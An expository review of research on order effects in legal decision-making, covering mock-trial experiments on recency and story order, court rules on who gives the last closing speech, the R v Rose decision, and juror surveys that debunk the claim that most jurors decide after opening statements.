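Engel and colleagues interpret this as people recognising that they have seen only part of the evidence and correcting for it. The contrast effect in the belief-adjustment model could produce the same pattern without any awareness of bias. Early leanings also seemed to persist. Among people who read the evidence in the same order, those who had leaned towards guilt gave final estimates about 24 points higher than those who had leaned towards innocence. This may be a primacy effect masked by a stronger recency effect, or some people may be more willing to believe that a defendant is guilty.

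Engel, Timme and Glöckner (2020) note in *Coherence-Based Reasoning and Order Effects in Legal Judgments*, the published version of this research, that coherence models can predict either primacy or recency, depending on how researchers specify them. The theory explains how people become confident in a disputed case, but it doesn't predict which side will benefit. Engel and Glöckner (2014) add in *Role Induced Bias in Court* that coherence shifts disappear after some time.

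### Why the results disagree

Pennington proposed that a realistic trial structure produces primacy. Later results do not support this as a general rule, since Costabile and Klein also moved witnesses within a trial but found recency, as did Enescu and Kuhn. The timing of the defence case may matter more specifically. In a trial with the usual structure, the whole defence case comes between the last prosecution witness and the verdict, so most of the benefit of testifying last for the prosecution may be gone by the time jurors decide. An experimenter could test this by moving the strongest prosecution witness within the prosecution's case, with and without a defence case afterwards.

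Another explanation, which Insko suggested in 1964, is that people who see witnesses in person tend towards recency, while people who read the evidence tend towards primacy. Stone's participants, who read the evidence, did show primacy. But the students in the 1968 experiment and Engel and colleagues' participants also read their material, and both groups showed recency.

Need for cognition, or how much people enjoy effortful thinking, may also affect the direction of the order effect. Kassin, Reddy and colleagues (1990) showed participants an ambiguous piece of evidence, with one side's explanation either before or after it. Participants with a high need for cognition were more influenced by explanations that came before the evidence, and those with a low need by explanations that came after. Saad varied the order of the two sides and the strength of their arguments in an experiment with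 224 people, and found a different pattern. People with a low need for cognition were more prone to an order effect when they rated the defendant's culpability, while those with a high need relied on the strength of the arguments. The strength of the prosecution's case also significantly affected the verdicts.

The most obvious explanation for recency is that jurors remember better what they heard last. In the 1968 experiment, memory and opinion both favoured the later side, and Costabile and Klein's analysis suggested that recall of the critical evidence accounted for part of their effect. However, people may also remember evidence better because it persuaded them, so a link between memory and verdict does not show which caused the other.

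A stronger test is to change what people can remember and see whether their verdicts change. In the 1968 experiment, researchers tried this by inserting material from another trial, either between the two cases or before the opinion rating. This had no effect on recency, but they thought the material might have been too short to cause much forgetting.

An order effect that depends on memory should also disappear when people can consult the evidence while they decide. Imhoff and Nickolaus let students turn back to either closing speech, as a German judge can consult notes, and found no order effect. But the Polish participants had their case summaries in front of them too and still showed recency, so memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The German students also had less to work out, since they only had to choose a sentence and each closing speech gave them a specific number.

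The experiments also differ in when they ask for a judgment. Qiao and Lagnado's criminal case showed recency only when people answered after every item. A 1998 experiment by Kerstholt and Jackson gave a similar result, except that single final judgments also showed recency when participants had received background information. Asking for one opinion halfway through has had mixed effects. In the Polish experiment, rating the first half of a case moved people's final ratings further towards the second half. In Engel and colleagues' experiments, stating a leaning halfway did not significantly change the order effect.

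The mixed results may be partly due to differences in the questions. The Polish participants rated guilt on a ten-point scale, while Engel and colleagues asked participants to choose between guilty and not guilty and told them they could change their minds. Engel and colleagues also found recency among people who gave no opinion until the end, so repeated questions cannot be the only cause of recency in mock trials.

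People who judge a whole set of evidence at once may still give the later set too much weight. In Qiao and Lagnado's first experiment, participants who answered after each complete set put the probability of guilt at 50% when the defence came last, but the probability calculated from their own assessments of the evidence was 63%. The two figures did not differ significantly when the prosecution came last. Participants may have found it hard to assess a whole set of evidence with a single number, so the gap could come from the calculation rather than from how they reached their verdicts.

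### Juries and lawyers

Most of these experiments measure the judgments of individuals, but juries decide as a group. Deliberation could correct an order effect if jurors remind each other of early evidence, but it could also make the effect larger. If twelve jurors voted independently at the rates in the second experiment of Engel and colleagues, about 56% of juries would begin with a majority for conviction when the prosecution's evidence came last, compared with about 4% when the defence's did. If the initial majority always won, the difference between the two orders would be about twice as large for juries as for individuals.

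In a one-sided case, the same process would make the effect smaller. If 90% of jurors would convict in one order and 80% in the other, almost every jury would begin with a majority for conviction. The difference between the orders would fall from ten points among jurors to about two among juries.

Some US states, including Arizona and Colorado, let jurors discuss the case before formal deliberation begins. JD Supra describes research on this practice in which evidence presented after the early discussion influenced the jury's verdict more than evidence presented before it. A discussion partway through a trial may therefore increase the recency effect in a group, as frequent questions can for an individual.

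Mock trials with fixed texts also leave out the choices lawyers make. A lawyer who speaks last can answer what the other side has just argued, and Insko's results suggest that this could matter more than the position itself. A lawyer who speaks early can tell jurors how to interpret the evidence before they see it. In a 1985 experiment by Wells, Wrightsman and Miene, the defence won more acquittals when it made its opening statement early in the trial than when it waited until the prosecution had presented its evidence.

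The effect of an opening statement may depend on the opponent's statement. Pyszczynski and Wrightsman (1981) compared brief opening statements with extensive ones that previewed the evidence. An extensive prosecution statement led to more guilty verdicts when the defence's statement was also extensive. An extensive defence statement reduced guilty verdicts only when the prosecution's was brief. A defence lawyer can therefore gain from speaking early even if presenting the whole case first would not help. Experiments with two blocks of evidence cannot separate these two effects.

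## Story order and witness order

A lawyer also has to decide how to arrange the evidence within a case. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie thought this choice mattered because jurors turn the evidence into a story before they reach a verdict. *Jury Decision Making*, a review by Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), calls this "story model" the most widely adopted approach to explaining how individual jurors decide.

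### How jurors build a story

Evidence reaches jurors in a jumble. Witnesses describe parts of the same events at different times, often nobody saw a crucial moment, and the rules of evidence can keep out information about motives. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, divide the juror's work into three stages:

1. The juror builds a causal account of what happened. It draws on the evidence, on knowledge of similar events and on expectations about what a complete story contains, such as goals, actions and consequences.
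2. The juror learns the possible verdicts from the judge's instructions, as lists of required features such as identity, mental state and circumstances.
3. The juror looks for the verdict that best fits the story. This may mean deciding whether a defendant who was "pinned against a wall" was "unable to escape", as a verdict of self-defence requires. If the story does not satisfy every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, the juror should acquit.

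Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, describe three factors that affect whether a juror accepts a story and feels sure of it. The first is coverage, which is how much of the evidence the story accounts for. The second is coherence, which has three parts: the story should not contradict itself or evidence the juror believes (consistency), should match what the juror knows about the world (plausibility), and should have all its parts, including motives (completeness). The third is uniqueness, which means that no other coherent story is available, and it adds to the juror's confidence.

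In the flooded-kitchen dispute, the tenant might say that a pipe dripped for weeks, the landlord ignored a letter about it, and the pipe burst. This story accounts for a plumber's report of corrosion. If the landlord then tells an equally coherent story, in which the tenant cracked the pipe while fitting a dishwasher, the tenant's story is no longer unique, and the judge should become less sure of it.

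Because plausibility depends on what jurors already know, the same evidence can support different stories for different people. In *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments*, Hastie (1999) speculates that African-Americans found it easier to believe that a detective had planted evidence in the O.J. Simpson murder case because they knew of more cases of police misconduct.

The judge carries forward a single number in the belief-adjustment model, but a summary of events in the story model, where the verdict depends on how coherent that summary is. Early evidence for the story model came from interviews in which mock jurors who chose different verdicts had constructed different stories, although they understood the verdicts similarly. In a later memory test, mock jurors were more likely to report recognising sentences from the story that matched their verdict, including sentences they had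 never heard. But jurors could have chosen a verdict first and then made up a story to justify it, so Pennington and Hastie needed an experiment that changed how easy each story was to build.

### The 1988 experiment

They reported this experiment in 1987 and published it in full in 1988. They played 130 college students a taped summary of a real murder trial, *Commonwealth v. Johnson*, in which the defendant claimed self-defence. The summary had 50 prosecution statements followed by 50 defence statements. After hearing a judge's instructions, the students chose between verdicts of murder and not guilty.

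In story order, a side's statements followed the sequence of events. In witness order, they followed the sequence in which witnesses gave them at the original trial. In the kitchen dispute, story order would run from the first drip to the letter to the burst pipe. In witness order, the plumber might describe the burst pipe first, then a neighbour could recall the drip, and the tenant could mention the letter last.

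Each side's evidence came in either story order or witness order, which gave four conditions. The table shows the percentage of students in each condition who chose the guilty verdict.

| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Pennington and Hastie's chapter in *Decision Making in Action* (1993) gives the same four figures. Convictions were most common when only the prosecution's evidence was in story order and least common when only the defence's was, a difference of 47 percentage points.

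That difference combines two changes, because the two conditions differ in both sides' arrangements. Presenting the prosecution's evidence in story order raised the conviction rate by 21.5 points, averaged over the defence's two arrangements, and presenting the defence's evidence in story order lowered it by 25.5 points, averaged over the prosecution's two. If the four groups were about equal in size, the 95% intervals are roughly 6 to 37 points for the prosecution and 10 to 41 for the defence. The experiment is therefore good evidence that arrangement matters, but it gives only a rough estimate of the size of the effect.

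The students also rated the strength of each side's case and their confidence in their verdict. They rated a case as stronger when it came in story order, and their rating of one side also depended on how the other side had arranged its evidence. Whichever verdict they chose, students were more confident when both sides used story order than when only one side or neither did. Pennington and Hastie describe the confidence results without giving average ratings.

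Pennington and Hastie had not predicted this result, but they took it as further evidence that the strength of the alternative story matters. However, the effect is in the opposite direction from their theory, because under the idea of uniqueness, two easily built stories should compete and leave the juror less sure. The students may have felt more confident simply because the whole case was easier to follow.

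### Arrangement within a side and order between sides

Pennington and Hastie's witness order was the order of testimony at the original trial, which they chose because it made the story harder to build. Some study guides wrongly define it as the order most likely to persuade the jury, for example with the best evidence first. The confusion may come partly from a shared surname, since D. C. Pennington's 1982 experiment put the strongest witnesses first.

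Revision cards on Get Revising, a website for students, make a related mistake when they describe the four conditions as controlling for primacy and recency effects. The prosecution came first in all four, so any advantage of speaking first or last is present in every condition, and comparing the conditions cannot reveal it. The 59% conviction rate when both sides used story order might include a large recency effect in favour of the defence, a primacy effect in favour of the prosecution, or neither.

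A study would need eight conditions to measure both influences, with each of the four in the table run once with the prosecution first and once with the defence first. In its review of earlier research, *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) also lists the advantage of chronological order separately from primacy and recency.

Rearranging a side's evidence into story order also changes which statements come first and last, so the effects of story order and position can still overlap. For example, a murder story might end with the killing, even if the last witness testified about something minor. If jurors give extra weight to the end of each case, as the averaging rule predicts, some of the gain from story order could come from a stronger final statement. An experimenter could check this by keeping each side's first and last statements in place and scrambling only those between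 them.

### Later tests

Pennington and Hastie returned to the question in 1992. As Qiao and Lagnado describe it, participants received the evidence either in story order or grouped by legal issue, which broke up the story. The arrangement again affected verdicts. Participants remembered the evidence equally well in all conditions, so story order did not affect verdicts simply by making the facts easier to recall.

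In the same series, the story model described people's reasoning better than Bayesian or step-by-step updating models when they gave one judgment at the end, but a step-by-step model fitted well when they answered after each block of evidence. The two theories may therefore describe how the same people reason in different tasks.

Qiao and Lagnado argue that it should matter little which side presents its evidence first to someone who builds a story from all the evidence, because that person cares about how the events fit together. As this predicts, their end-of-sequence group showed no order effect. However, Engel and colleagues found recency among people who gave no opinion until the end, so building a story does not always prevent order effects.

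Hastie describes two unpublished experiments on how stories compete. In one, 48% to 54% of mock jurors convicted when the defence told a weak story, compared with 42% to 45% when it told none. Hastie concludes that a weak story is worse than no story, but the difference was not statistically reliable, so the data show only that the weak story did not seem to help. In the other, 75% convicted when an opening statement introduced the prosecution's story, compared with 40% when it introduced the defence's. The reported test result implies that only about 40 people took part, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 35 points.

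Most of this research concerned individuals. In *Telling Tales in Court* (1991), the legal scholar Richard Lempert suggested that a jury might also try to agree on a collective story, but he knew of no systematic test of this. In *Jury decision making and the Story Model* (2008), Reardon showed participants a videotaped trial and had them deliberate for about half an hour, some groups in an evidence-driven style and others in a verdict-driven one.

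The results were hard to reconcile with a simple advantage for story order. Among students in verdict-driven groups, accounts favouring the prosecution were more consistent when the prosecution's case came in story order. In evidence-driven groups, they were more consistent when the defence's case did. Both patterns reversed among community members, so presenting the prosecution's case in story order made these accounts more consistent in only two of the four combinations. Reardon did find that some measures of story consistency influenced judgments of guilt, which supports a link between stories and verdicts more than a link between the order of evidence and stories.

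### Criticisms and limits

In *That's not the whole story*, Connor Desai and Lagnado object that the story model does not explain how jurors judge whether a witness is credible, or how that judgment affects the story. They point to research suggesting that people reason with networks of causes, in which a statement can be true, mistaken or a lie. In an experiment that Desai, Reimers and Lagnado report in *Consistency and credibility in legal reasoning*, the consistency of the testimony affected judgments of both guilt and credibility, while the defendant's prior convictions affected neither. The story model also gives consistency an important role, so this result is compatible with both accounts.

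Hastie and Pennington, in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, acknowledge that jurors may give too much weight to a consistent and plausible story and too little to the credibility of its sources. A side could then win by presenting weak evidence as a good story. They also note that they had studied typical criminal cases, not trials that provoke strong emotion or prejudice. Almost all their mock jurors reasoned by using stories, but a few skipped parts of the process.

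Experienced judges may differ from jurors in the final stage, choosing a verdict. Hastie and Pennington observed four trial judges working through two of their cases. Like jurors, the judges built narratives, but they usually chose a verdict by comparing the case with ones they remembered, such as a typical barroom brawl. They also paid more attention to credibility than jurors did. Four judges are too few to show whether these habits reduce the advantage of a well-arranged case.

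### How much arrangement could gain a side

In the 1988 experiment, story order helped the prosecution by 21.5 points and the defence by 25.5 on average. These effects are close to the 26-point difference from speaking order in Engel and colleagues' second experiment, but the estimates are too imprecise to show which kind of order matters more. Other mock trials found little or no effect of speaking order on verdicts or sentences, so how each side arranges its evidence could matter more in some cases.

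However, the comparison probably overstates the effect of evidence order. The judge's instructions came directly after the evidence, so no lawyer could put scattered testimony back into sequence in a closing speech. In a real trial, a good closing speech might restore some of the persuasiveness that a side lost by presenting its evidence in witness order.

Both sides can also use story order, but only one can speak last. When both sides used witness order, the conviction rate was 63%. It rose to 78% when only the prosecution switched to story order and fell to 31% when only the defence did. Once one side has switched, the other also gains by switching, which brings the rate to 59%. The four-point difference from the original 63% could easily be due to chance.

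A rough calculation shows how the two influences might combine. In the experiment by Engel and colleagues, putting the prosecution last instead of first multiplied the odds of conviction by about 3. In the 1988 experiment, story order multiplied a side's odds of winning by about 2.8, averaged over the two sides. The calculation assumes that the two sides are equally strong, that the judge favours the last speaker as much as in the experiment by Engel and colleagues, and that the two effects are independent, which no experiment described here has tested.

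| Who uses story order | First speaker wins | Last speaker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 37% | 63% |
| Only the first speaker | 62% | 38% |
| Only the last speaker | 17% | 83% |
| Both sides | 37% | 63% |

On these assumptions, the benefit of a better-arranged case outweighs the disadvantage of speaking first. If both sides arrange their cases equally well, the side that speaks last keeps its full advantage.

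The format of a contest may affect how far each side can use story order. In one long speech, a side can tell its story from beginning to end. In several short rounds, the opponent interrupts the story, and a speaker who answers objections point by point follows the opponent's order. The last speaker may therefore have to choose between answering every objection and telling a clear story.

Some disputes have no sequence of events to follow. Pennington and Hastie argue that people in other fields also build explanations, but in different forms. They describe research in which novices reasoned about the economy through people's goals, much as in a story, while experts traced causal links between quantities such as interest rates and the federal deficit. In a debate about economic policy, the best order of arguments for an expert judge might follow those links. The conviction rates from a murder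 trial do not indicate how much more persuasive that order would be.

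## Court rules on who opens and who closes

Lawyers choose how to arrange their evidence, but the law usually determines which side speaks last. Criminal trials generally begin with the prosecution's accusation. Legal systems differ more in the order of the closing speeches, in which each side sums up its case before the verdict.

### Four rules for closing speeches

*Rule 29.1. Closing Argument* (2015), part of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, took effect in 1975. It has the US government argue first, the defence reply and the government then rebut. The House Judiciary Committee endorsed the rule and took the view that a prosecutor who gives up the first speech also gives up the rebuttal. This stops the government from saving its whole argument until the defence can no longer answer it.

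Under Canada's Criminal Code (1985), the defence addresses the jury last if it calls no witnesses; otherwise, the prosecution does. When several people are tried together and any of them calls a witness, all of them must address the jury before the prosecutor does.

In England and Wales, the defence has given its closing speech after the prosecution's since the Criminal Procedure (Right of Reply) Act 1964. The judge then sums up the case, so neither side's speech is the last thing the jury hears.

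Section 258 of Germany's Code of Criminal Procedure gives the defendant the last word. According to Engel and colleagues, German courts have extended this right to defence lawyers. If the prosecution responds to the defence's closing speech, the defence lawyer may speak again and the prosecution may not. The defence can use the last word to go through all the evidence again or introduce more.

| Legal system | Order of closing speeches | Who speaks last |
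|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | Government, defence, government | Government |
| Canada, if the defence calls witnesses | Defence, prosecution | Prosecution |
| Canada, if it calls none | Prosecution, defence | Defence |
| England and Wales | Prosecution, defence | Defence |
| Germany | Prosecution, defence, with further replies possible | Defendant |

### Burden of proof and fairness

The American rule's drafters explained in 1974 that defendants should know the prosecution's actual arguments before deciding whether and how to reply. This is a good reason for the prosecution to speak first, but not for it to speak last as well. If anything, it counts against the prosecution's rebuttal, because the defendant can't answer a new point made there.

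The rebuttal is usually justified by the burden of proof. Since the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, it gets the last chance to persuade the jury. The Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules (2021), which considers changes to the federal rules, had on its agenda a proposal from a member of the public to abolish the rebuttal. The proposal came with *Why Should the Prosecutor Get the Last Word?* (2000), an article by John Mitchell, a law professor and former defence lawyer.

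Mitchell argues that the burden of proof is deliberately heavy. To protect the innocent, criminal law accepts that some guilty people will go free, so it makes little sense to compensate the prosecution by letting it speak last. The usual justification also assumes that speaking last is an advantage, and that advantage makes the rule questionable. Mitchell would still have the prosecution speak first, because it has the burden of proof, but let the defence reply last.

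Mitchell also reports the argument that a defendant can appeal if the prosecutor says something improper in the rebuttal, whereas the prosecution has no remedy if the defence does so in the last speech. But this argument supports only a limited right of reply, such as the one Minnesota had until 1999. Zollar (1999) explains in *Order of final argument; prosecutorial rebuttal* that a prosecutor there could ask to answer a misstatement of law or fact, or an inflammatory or prejudicial remark, and had to confine the rebuttal to that.

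American courts have rejected constitutional challenges to the prosecution's right to argue last since 1823, with very little analysis in Mitchell's view. A California court reasoned in 1984 that due process does not require the two sides to have identical procedural rights, as their unequal burdens of proof show. But at the time Mitchell wrote, California let the defence argue last when a jury was choosing a penalty, because neither side had the burden of proof at that stage. In Florida, defendants who presented no evidence except their own testimony also argued last.

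### Lawson's double advantage

In 1968 the legal scholar Robert Lawson published *Order of Presentation as a Factor in Jury Persuasion*. According to Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons*, Lawson argued that American prosecutors gain from primacy because they open first, and from recency because they close last. He was fairly confident that primacy effects influence jurors, and asked whether the prosecution's advantage frustrates the jury's deliberations. One possible remedy was to warn jurors about first impressions, since a study had found that such a warning reduced primacy.

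The mock-trial experiments described earlier reversed the order of the two sides or changed when evidence was presented. None compared trials with and without a rebuttal, so they test Lawson's argument only indirectly.

The evidence available in 1968 did not justify much confidence in primacy, because several experiments since Lund's had found recency. Miller and Campbell, for example, found it when a week separated the two sides and students judged immediately after the second. A long trial resembles that condition, because days or weeks may pass between the opening statements and the closing speeches.

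Later research partly supports both halves of the argument. Most mock trials that reverse the order of the two cases have found recency effects, which would make the final speech valuable. An early opening statement also helped the defence in the experiment by Wells, Wrightsman and Miene, most of all when it came before the prosecution's. However, an American defence lawyer can usually open straight after the prosecutor, so the prosecution's lead may last less than an hour.

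In the earlier belief-adjustment calculation, speaking first added little for a side that already spoke last, so the rebuttal may matter much more than the first opening. But Imhoff and Nickolaus changed only the order of the closing speeches and found almost no effect on sentences. The recency effects in other mock trials came mostly from changing the order of the evidence, and having a rebuttal speech does not let American prosecutors present their evidence last.

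### R v Rose

A Canadian murder case shows how the last speech can matter even if jurors have no bias towards what they hear last. Jeffrey Rose stood trial for strangling his mother. He said she had killed herself and he had panicked and disposed of her body. In *Interrogating the prosecution process*, the legal scholar Martin describes the case as close. The mother had a history of suicide attempts, and pathologists for both sides agreed that suicide could explain the death as readily as homicide.

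The last defence witness, a pathologist, told the prosecutor that the victim's face would have been blue until someone removed the cord from her neck, and that a reasonably skilled observer would have noticed the colour. Because Rose had called witnesses, his lawyer had to address the jury first, and did not mention this evidence. The prosecutor then pointed out that Rose had never described the victim's face as blue, and invited the jury to conclude that it had not been. The trial judge refused either to let the defence reply or to comment on the point, and the jury convicted Rose of second-degree murder.

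In *R. v. Rose* (1998), Rose argued before the Supreme Court of Canada that the rule on speaking order violated his constitutional rights to answer the case against him, to a fair trial and to the presumption of innocence. The rule also made him choose between calling witnesses and replying to the prosecution's closing speech. The court dismissed his appeal by five votes to four.

Justices Cory, Iacobucci and Bastarache, with Justice Gonthier agreeing, held that a right to answer the prosecution does not include a right to speak after it, because the defence is answering the evidence and the prosecution's theory of the case, and it knows both before the closing speeches. They thought Rose's lawyer should have realised from the prosecutor's questions that the blue face mattered, and that leaving it out was a tactical decision. They accepted that letting defendants choose whether to speak first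 or last might improve the law. They said a trial judge could correct an unfair speech when instructing the jury. In the clearest cases of unfairness, such as when the prosecution misled the defence about its theory, the judge could let the defence reply.

These justices cited psychology papers by Robert Lana (1961), D. P. Schultz (1963) and Lawson (1969), and a 1978 book by Michael Saks and Reid Hastie. They also relied on the opinion of experienced defence lawyers, many of whom prefer to speak first, while the evidence is fresh in jurors' minds. Justice L'Heureux-Dubé, who wrote separately but joined them to form the majority, accepted that a bias in favour of the prosecution would be unconstitutional but concluded that the research showed no particular advantage in speaking last.

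Mixed results do not show that there is no advantage. The majority's list also omitted the 1972 experiment by Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli, which had mostly found recency effects.

Justice Binnie's dissent, joined by Chief Justice Lamer and Justices McLachlin and Major, did not cite the psychological studies. Binnie argued from first principles that skilful advocacy shapes evidence into a story, so a party may need to answer the "spin" as well as the facts. He added that most common-law jurisdictions either allow a right of reply or let the defence choose to speak last. He pointed to the wrongful conviction of Guy Paul Morin as a warning of the harm unanswered argument can do.

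Martin accuses the majority of picking convenient findings from old research, and objects that the studies tested whether the first or second speech was more persuasive, not Rose's problem of a prosecutor who can offer a new interpretation that nobody is allowed to answer. The feature-debate model supports this objection, because in it the last debater can gain even when the judge handles every revealed fact correctly. An experiment that swaps two fixed speeches and finds no order effect would therefore not show that the Canadian rule is harmless. The American order would have let Rose's lawyer hear the blue-face argument before replying, but the prosecutor could still have raised another new point in the rebuttal.

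### The German experiments on the last word

Engel and colleagues used the case of Hans and the stolen money in their two experiments, which tested whether the difference between American and German law matters. The participants' average age was 22 in the first experiment and 25 in the second. They took part anonymously online and were paid €10. They acted as jurors and received an American federal court's model instruction on reasonable doubt.

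In the first experiment, one group read five incriminating pieces of evidence, then one neutral, three exonerating and one more neutral piece. The other group read the same evidence in a mixed order. In the second experiment, the reported totals imply that 89 people read the incriminating evidence first, 119 read the exonerating evidence first and 124 read the evidence in the mixed order.

The main result was the recency effect described earlier, with conviction rates differing by about 26 points in the second experiment. The first experiment was a weaker test because its mixed order also ended with an exonerating item, so it compared ending on a block of exonerating evidence with ending on a single piece.

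Engel and colleagues also tested whether the order changes how likely guilt seems, and whether this in turn changes the verdict. They found this indirect effect in both experiments. However, participants gave their verdict before estimating the probability of guilt, so some may have chosen an estimate that justified their verdict.

The researchers conclude that a legal system meant to prevent false convictions should give the defendant the last word. They consider the American rule problematic given the presumption of innocence. They add that a biased estimate of guilt could affect the severity of the punishment even when it does not change the verdict. But they are not worried about judges who form a provisional opinion, as German judges must when deciding whether a case should go to trial. Participants who stated an early leaning later corrected for it. The researchers warn against overinterpreting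 the results because some effects on verdicts were only weakly significant.

The conclusion about the last word goes beyond what the experiments tested. They included no closing speeches, and one side had the "last word" when all of its evidence came last. In an ordinary trial, under either country's rule, the defence can still present evidence after the prosecution's main case. The 26-point difference is therefore not an estimate of the effect of abolishing the rebuttal in American courts. Engel and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately exaggerated the contrast, and that the richer context of a real trial might cancel out the effect of the closing speeches.

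The case for giving the defendant the last word also depends on how many of the defendants whose verdicts it changes are innocent. Mitchell quotes the old principle that it is better to let ten guilty people go than to convict one innocent person. If one wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals, a rule that produces more acquittals is worthwhile when more than one in eleven of the additional people acquitted are innocent. Given the evidence against Hans, the chance that he was innocent was below one in a thousand. In cases like his, almost every extra acquittal would be a mistake, so the argument for the last word is stronger when the evidence is weaker.

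### Verdicts before and after a rule change

No study appears to have compared real verdicts before and after a change in the order of closing speeches, though England's 1964 Act and Minnesota's rule changes were both opportunities to do so. According to Mitchell, Minnesota was once the only US state where the defendant always argued last. A 1999 act replaced the limited rebuttal that Zollar describes with an unrestricted one, which is still in the Minnesota Statutes' *Order of Final Argument* (2024).

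The 1999 act applied only to crimes committed on or after 1 August of that year, so for some time the state's courts could hold trials under either rule. A researcher could compare verdicts reached under the two rules in the same months, which would rule out most other changes in the courts as explanations for any difference. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the older cases would have taken longer to reach trial and might have been more complicated.

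A study comparing conviction rates under two rules would also need many trials. If juries convicted in 75% of trials under one rule and 80% under the other, the study would need about 1,100 trials under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 70% and 80%, it would need about 300 under each. A rule change might also affect who goes to trial. If defendants expect the new rule to hurt their chances, those with weaker cases may plead guilty. The remaining defendants would have stronger cases, so the conviction rate might stay the same even though the rebuttal had made juries more likely to convict.

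Canada's rule produces both speaking orders every year, but comparing verdicts directly would be misleading because defendants who call witnesses probably differ from those who don't, and the witnesses themselves affect the verdict. Joint trials would allow a fairer comparison, because a defendant who calls no witnesses still loses the right to speak last if a co-defendant calls one. Researchers could compare these defendants with those in joint trials where no defendant called a witness, although the co-defendant's witness might also help or harm the defendant who called none.

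## When real jurors form an opinion

Surveys of people who have served on juries suggest that far fewer jurors make up their minds during the opening statements, before seeing any evidence, than many trial lawyers believe. Lawyers often cite a figure of 80%. If most jurors did decide this early, the start of a trial would matter far more than the last word.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

*Do Jurors Decide After Opening Statements?* (Polavin, 2022) quotes two typical claims from legal publications, one that up to 80% of jurors decide immediately after the opening statements and another that 80% to 90% do. Polavin, who writes for a litigation consultancy, looked for the research behind such figures. None of the sources had done any, and many gave no reliable citation.

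Lawyers usually credit *The American Jury*, a 1966 book by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel of the University of Chicago. Zeisel tried to correct them in a 1987 article, "A Jury Hoax". He wrote that he and Kalven had never made such a discovery and "never even asked the question". The words "opening statement" do not appear in the book's 438 pages.

Zeisel suspected that lawyers had garbled a real finding about the first ballot, the vote a jury takes at or near the start of its deliberations. Broeder (1959) had described an early version of that finding in *The University of Chicago Jury Project*, which Polavin names as another possible origin of the myth. The Chicago researchers interviewed more than 1,500 jurors from 213 criminal cases in Chicago and Brooklyn. The first ballot was unanimous in 30% of the cases. In the rest, the side with the majority on that ballot won about nine times in ten.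 Broeder concluded that most criminal cases are decided during the trial, not during the deliberations.

But the first ballot comes after the evidence, the closing speeches and the judge's instructions. A jury that has mostly settled on a verdict by then could have done so at any point in the trial. Broeder's article also reports that judges agreed with the jury's verdict in 81% of criminal cases. Someone may have attached that number, which is close to 80, to the wrong finding, although nobody has shown this.

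*Do not ignore this opening statement* (Vinson and Hanley, 1989) replied to Zeisel's denial in the same lawyers' journal. Donald Vinson, a jury consultant, later wrote with David Davis that the vast majority of jurors lean towards a verdict during or just after the opening statements, and that these early views usually match their final ones. They based this on their consulting experience.

The claim still circulates in articles such as one published in The Conversation in 2024, in which a teacher of trial advocacy at Harvard Law School wrote that 65% to 75% of jurors make up their minds after the opening statement and that 85% of those keep the same position to the end. The article attributes the figures to "academic psychologists" but cites no study. It also concludes that more than two-thirds of the jury will have reached a lasting decision, but 85% of 65% to 75% is only 55% to 64%.

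A different version of the claim appeared in the Vermont Law Review in 2026, where Crump's *Beginning the Trial Without Becoming an Outlaw* quotes a trial guide's statement that between 30% and 75% of jurors decide at the end of the opening statement. The guide credits this to Kalven and Zeisel. Crump qualifies the statement, saying it means only that an opening gives jurors a framework for judging credibility. The journal's editors inserted a note that calls the attribution a fabrication and quotes Zeisel's denial. Judges have also repeated the 80% figure in decisions, according to *Collective Wisdom Opening Statement June 2024* (2024), which calls it a myth.

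### Asking jurors after the trial

Two large surveys asked real jurors when they began to favour a side. Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues (2000), in *The Timing of Opinion Formation by Jurors in Civil Cases*, used answers from 1,385 jurors in 172 civil trials in Arizona. They collected the data to evaluate a 1995 reform that allowed civil jurors to discuss the evidence during the trial. Jurors reported when they started leaning towards one side, whether and when they changed their minds, and when they finally decided.

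Waters and Hans (2009), in *A Jury of One*, analysed a survey of 3,497 jurors in trials for felonies, the more serious crimes. The trials took place in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C., and 92% of jurors responded, so the results are unlikely to reflect only jurors with strong views. Waters and Hans also compared their results with the earlier civil survey. The table shows when jurors said they had started leaning towards a side.

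| Stage of the trial | Civil jurors | Criminal jurors |
|---|---|---|
| Opening statements | Few | 9% |
| Plaintiff's or prosecution's evidence | 24% | 37% |
| Defence's evidence | 19% | 15% |
| Closing speeches and judge's instructions | Relatively few | About 18% (the remainder) |
| Deliberation | About 20% | 20% |

About 46% of the criminal jurors were leaning towards a side by the end of the prosecution's evidence, about 61% by the end of the defence's, and about 80% by the time deliberation began. The popular figure is therefore roughly right for the share of jurors leaning towards a side by the end of the trial, but not for the share who have decided near its start.

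In the criminal survey, 62% of jurors said they had changed their minds at least once. They could name more than one stage at which this happened, and the most common were deliberation (24%) and the prosecution's evidence (18%).

Waters and Hans confirmed that the first ballot strongly predicts the verdict. When at least eight of twelve jurors, or a similar majority, favoured conviction on the first vote, 89% of juries convicted, and when a similar majority favoured acquittal, 87% acquitted. The changes in jurors' opinions are compatible with this pattern because much of the movement came before that vote, while jurors were still listening to the evidence. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out, leaving the balance of the jury the same.

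Some jurors who change their minds during deliberation may be responding to pressure. Waters and Hans asked jurors what verdict they would have given as a "one-person jury". About 8% would have decided differently from their jury but went along with it. More than 40% of these jurors said they had changed their minds during deliberation, compared with about 25% of the others.

In the civil survey, jurors in complex cases took longer to make up their minds. More educated jurors began leaning earlier than others but changed their minds more often and decided later, so an early leaning doesn't reliably show that a juror has stopped listening.

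Neither survey measures an order effect, because the plaintiff or prosecution always went first. More jurors in criminal trials began leaning during the prosecution's evidence than during the defence's, but the prosecution's case may have been longer. A juror can also lean towards the defence during the prosecution's evidence because its witnesses are weak. Early opinions evidently did not all favour the side that went first, since only 15% of jurors on juries that mostly voted to acquit had no leaning when deliberation began, compared with 21% on juries that mostly voted to convict.

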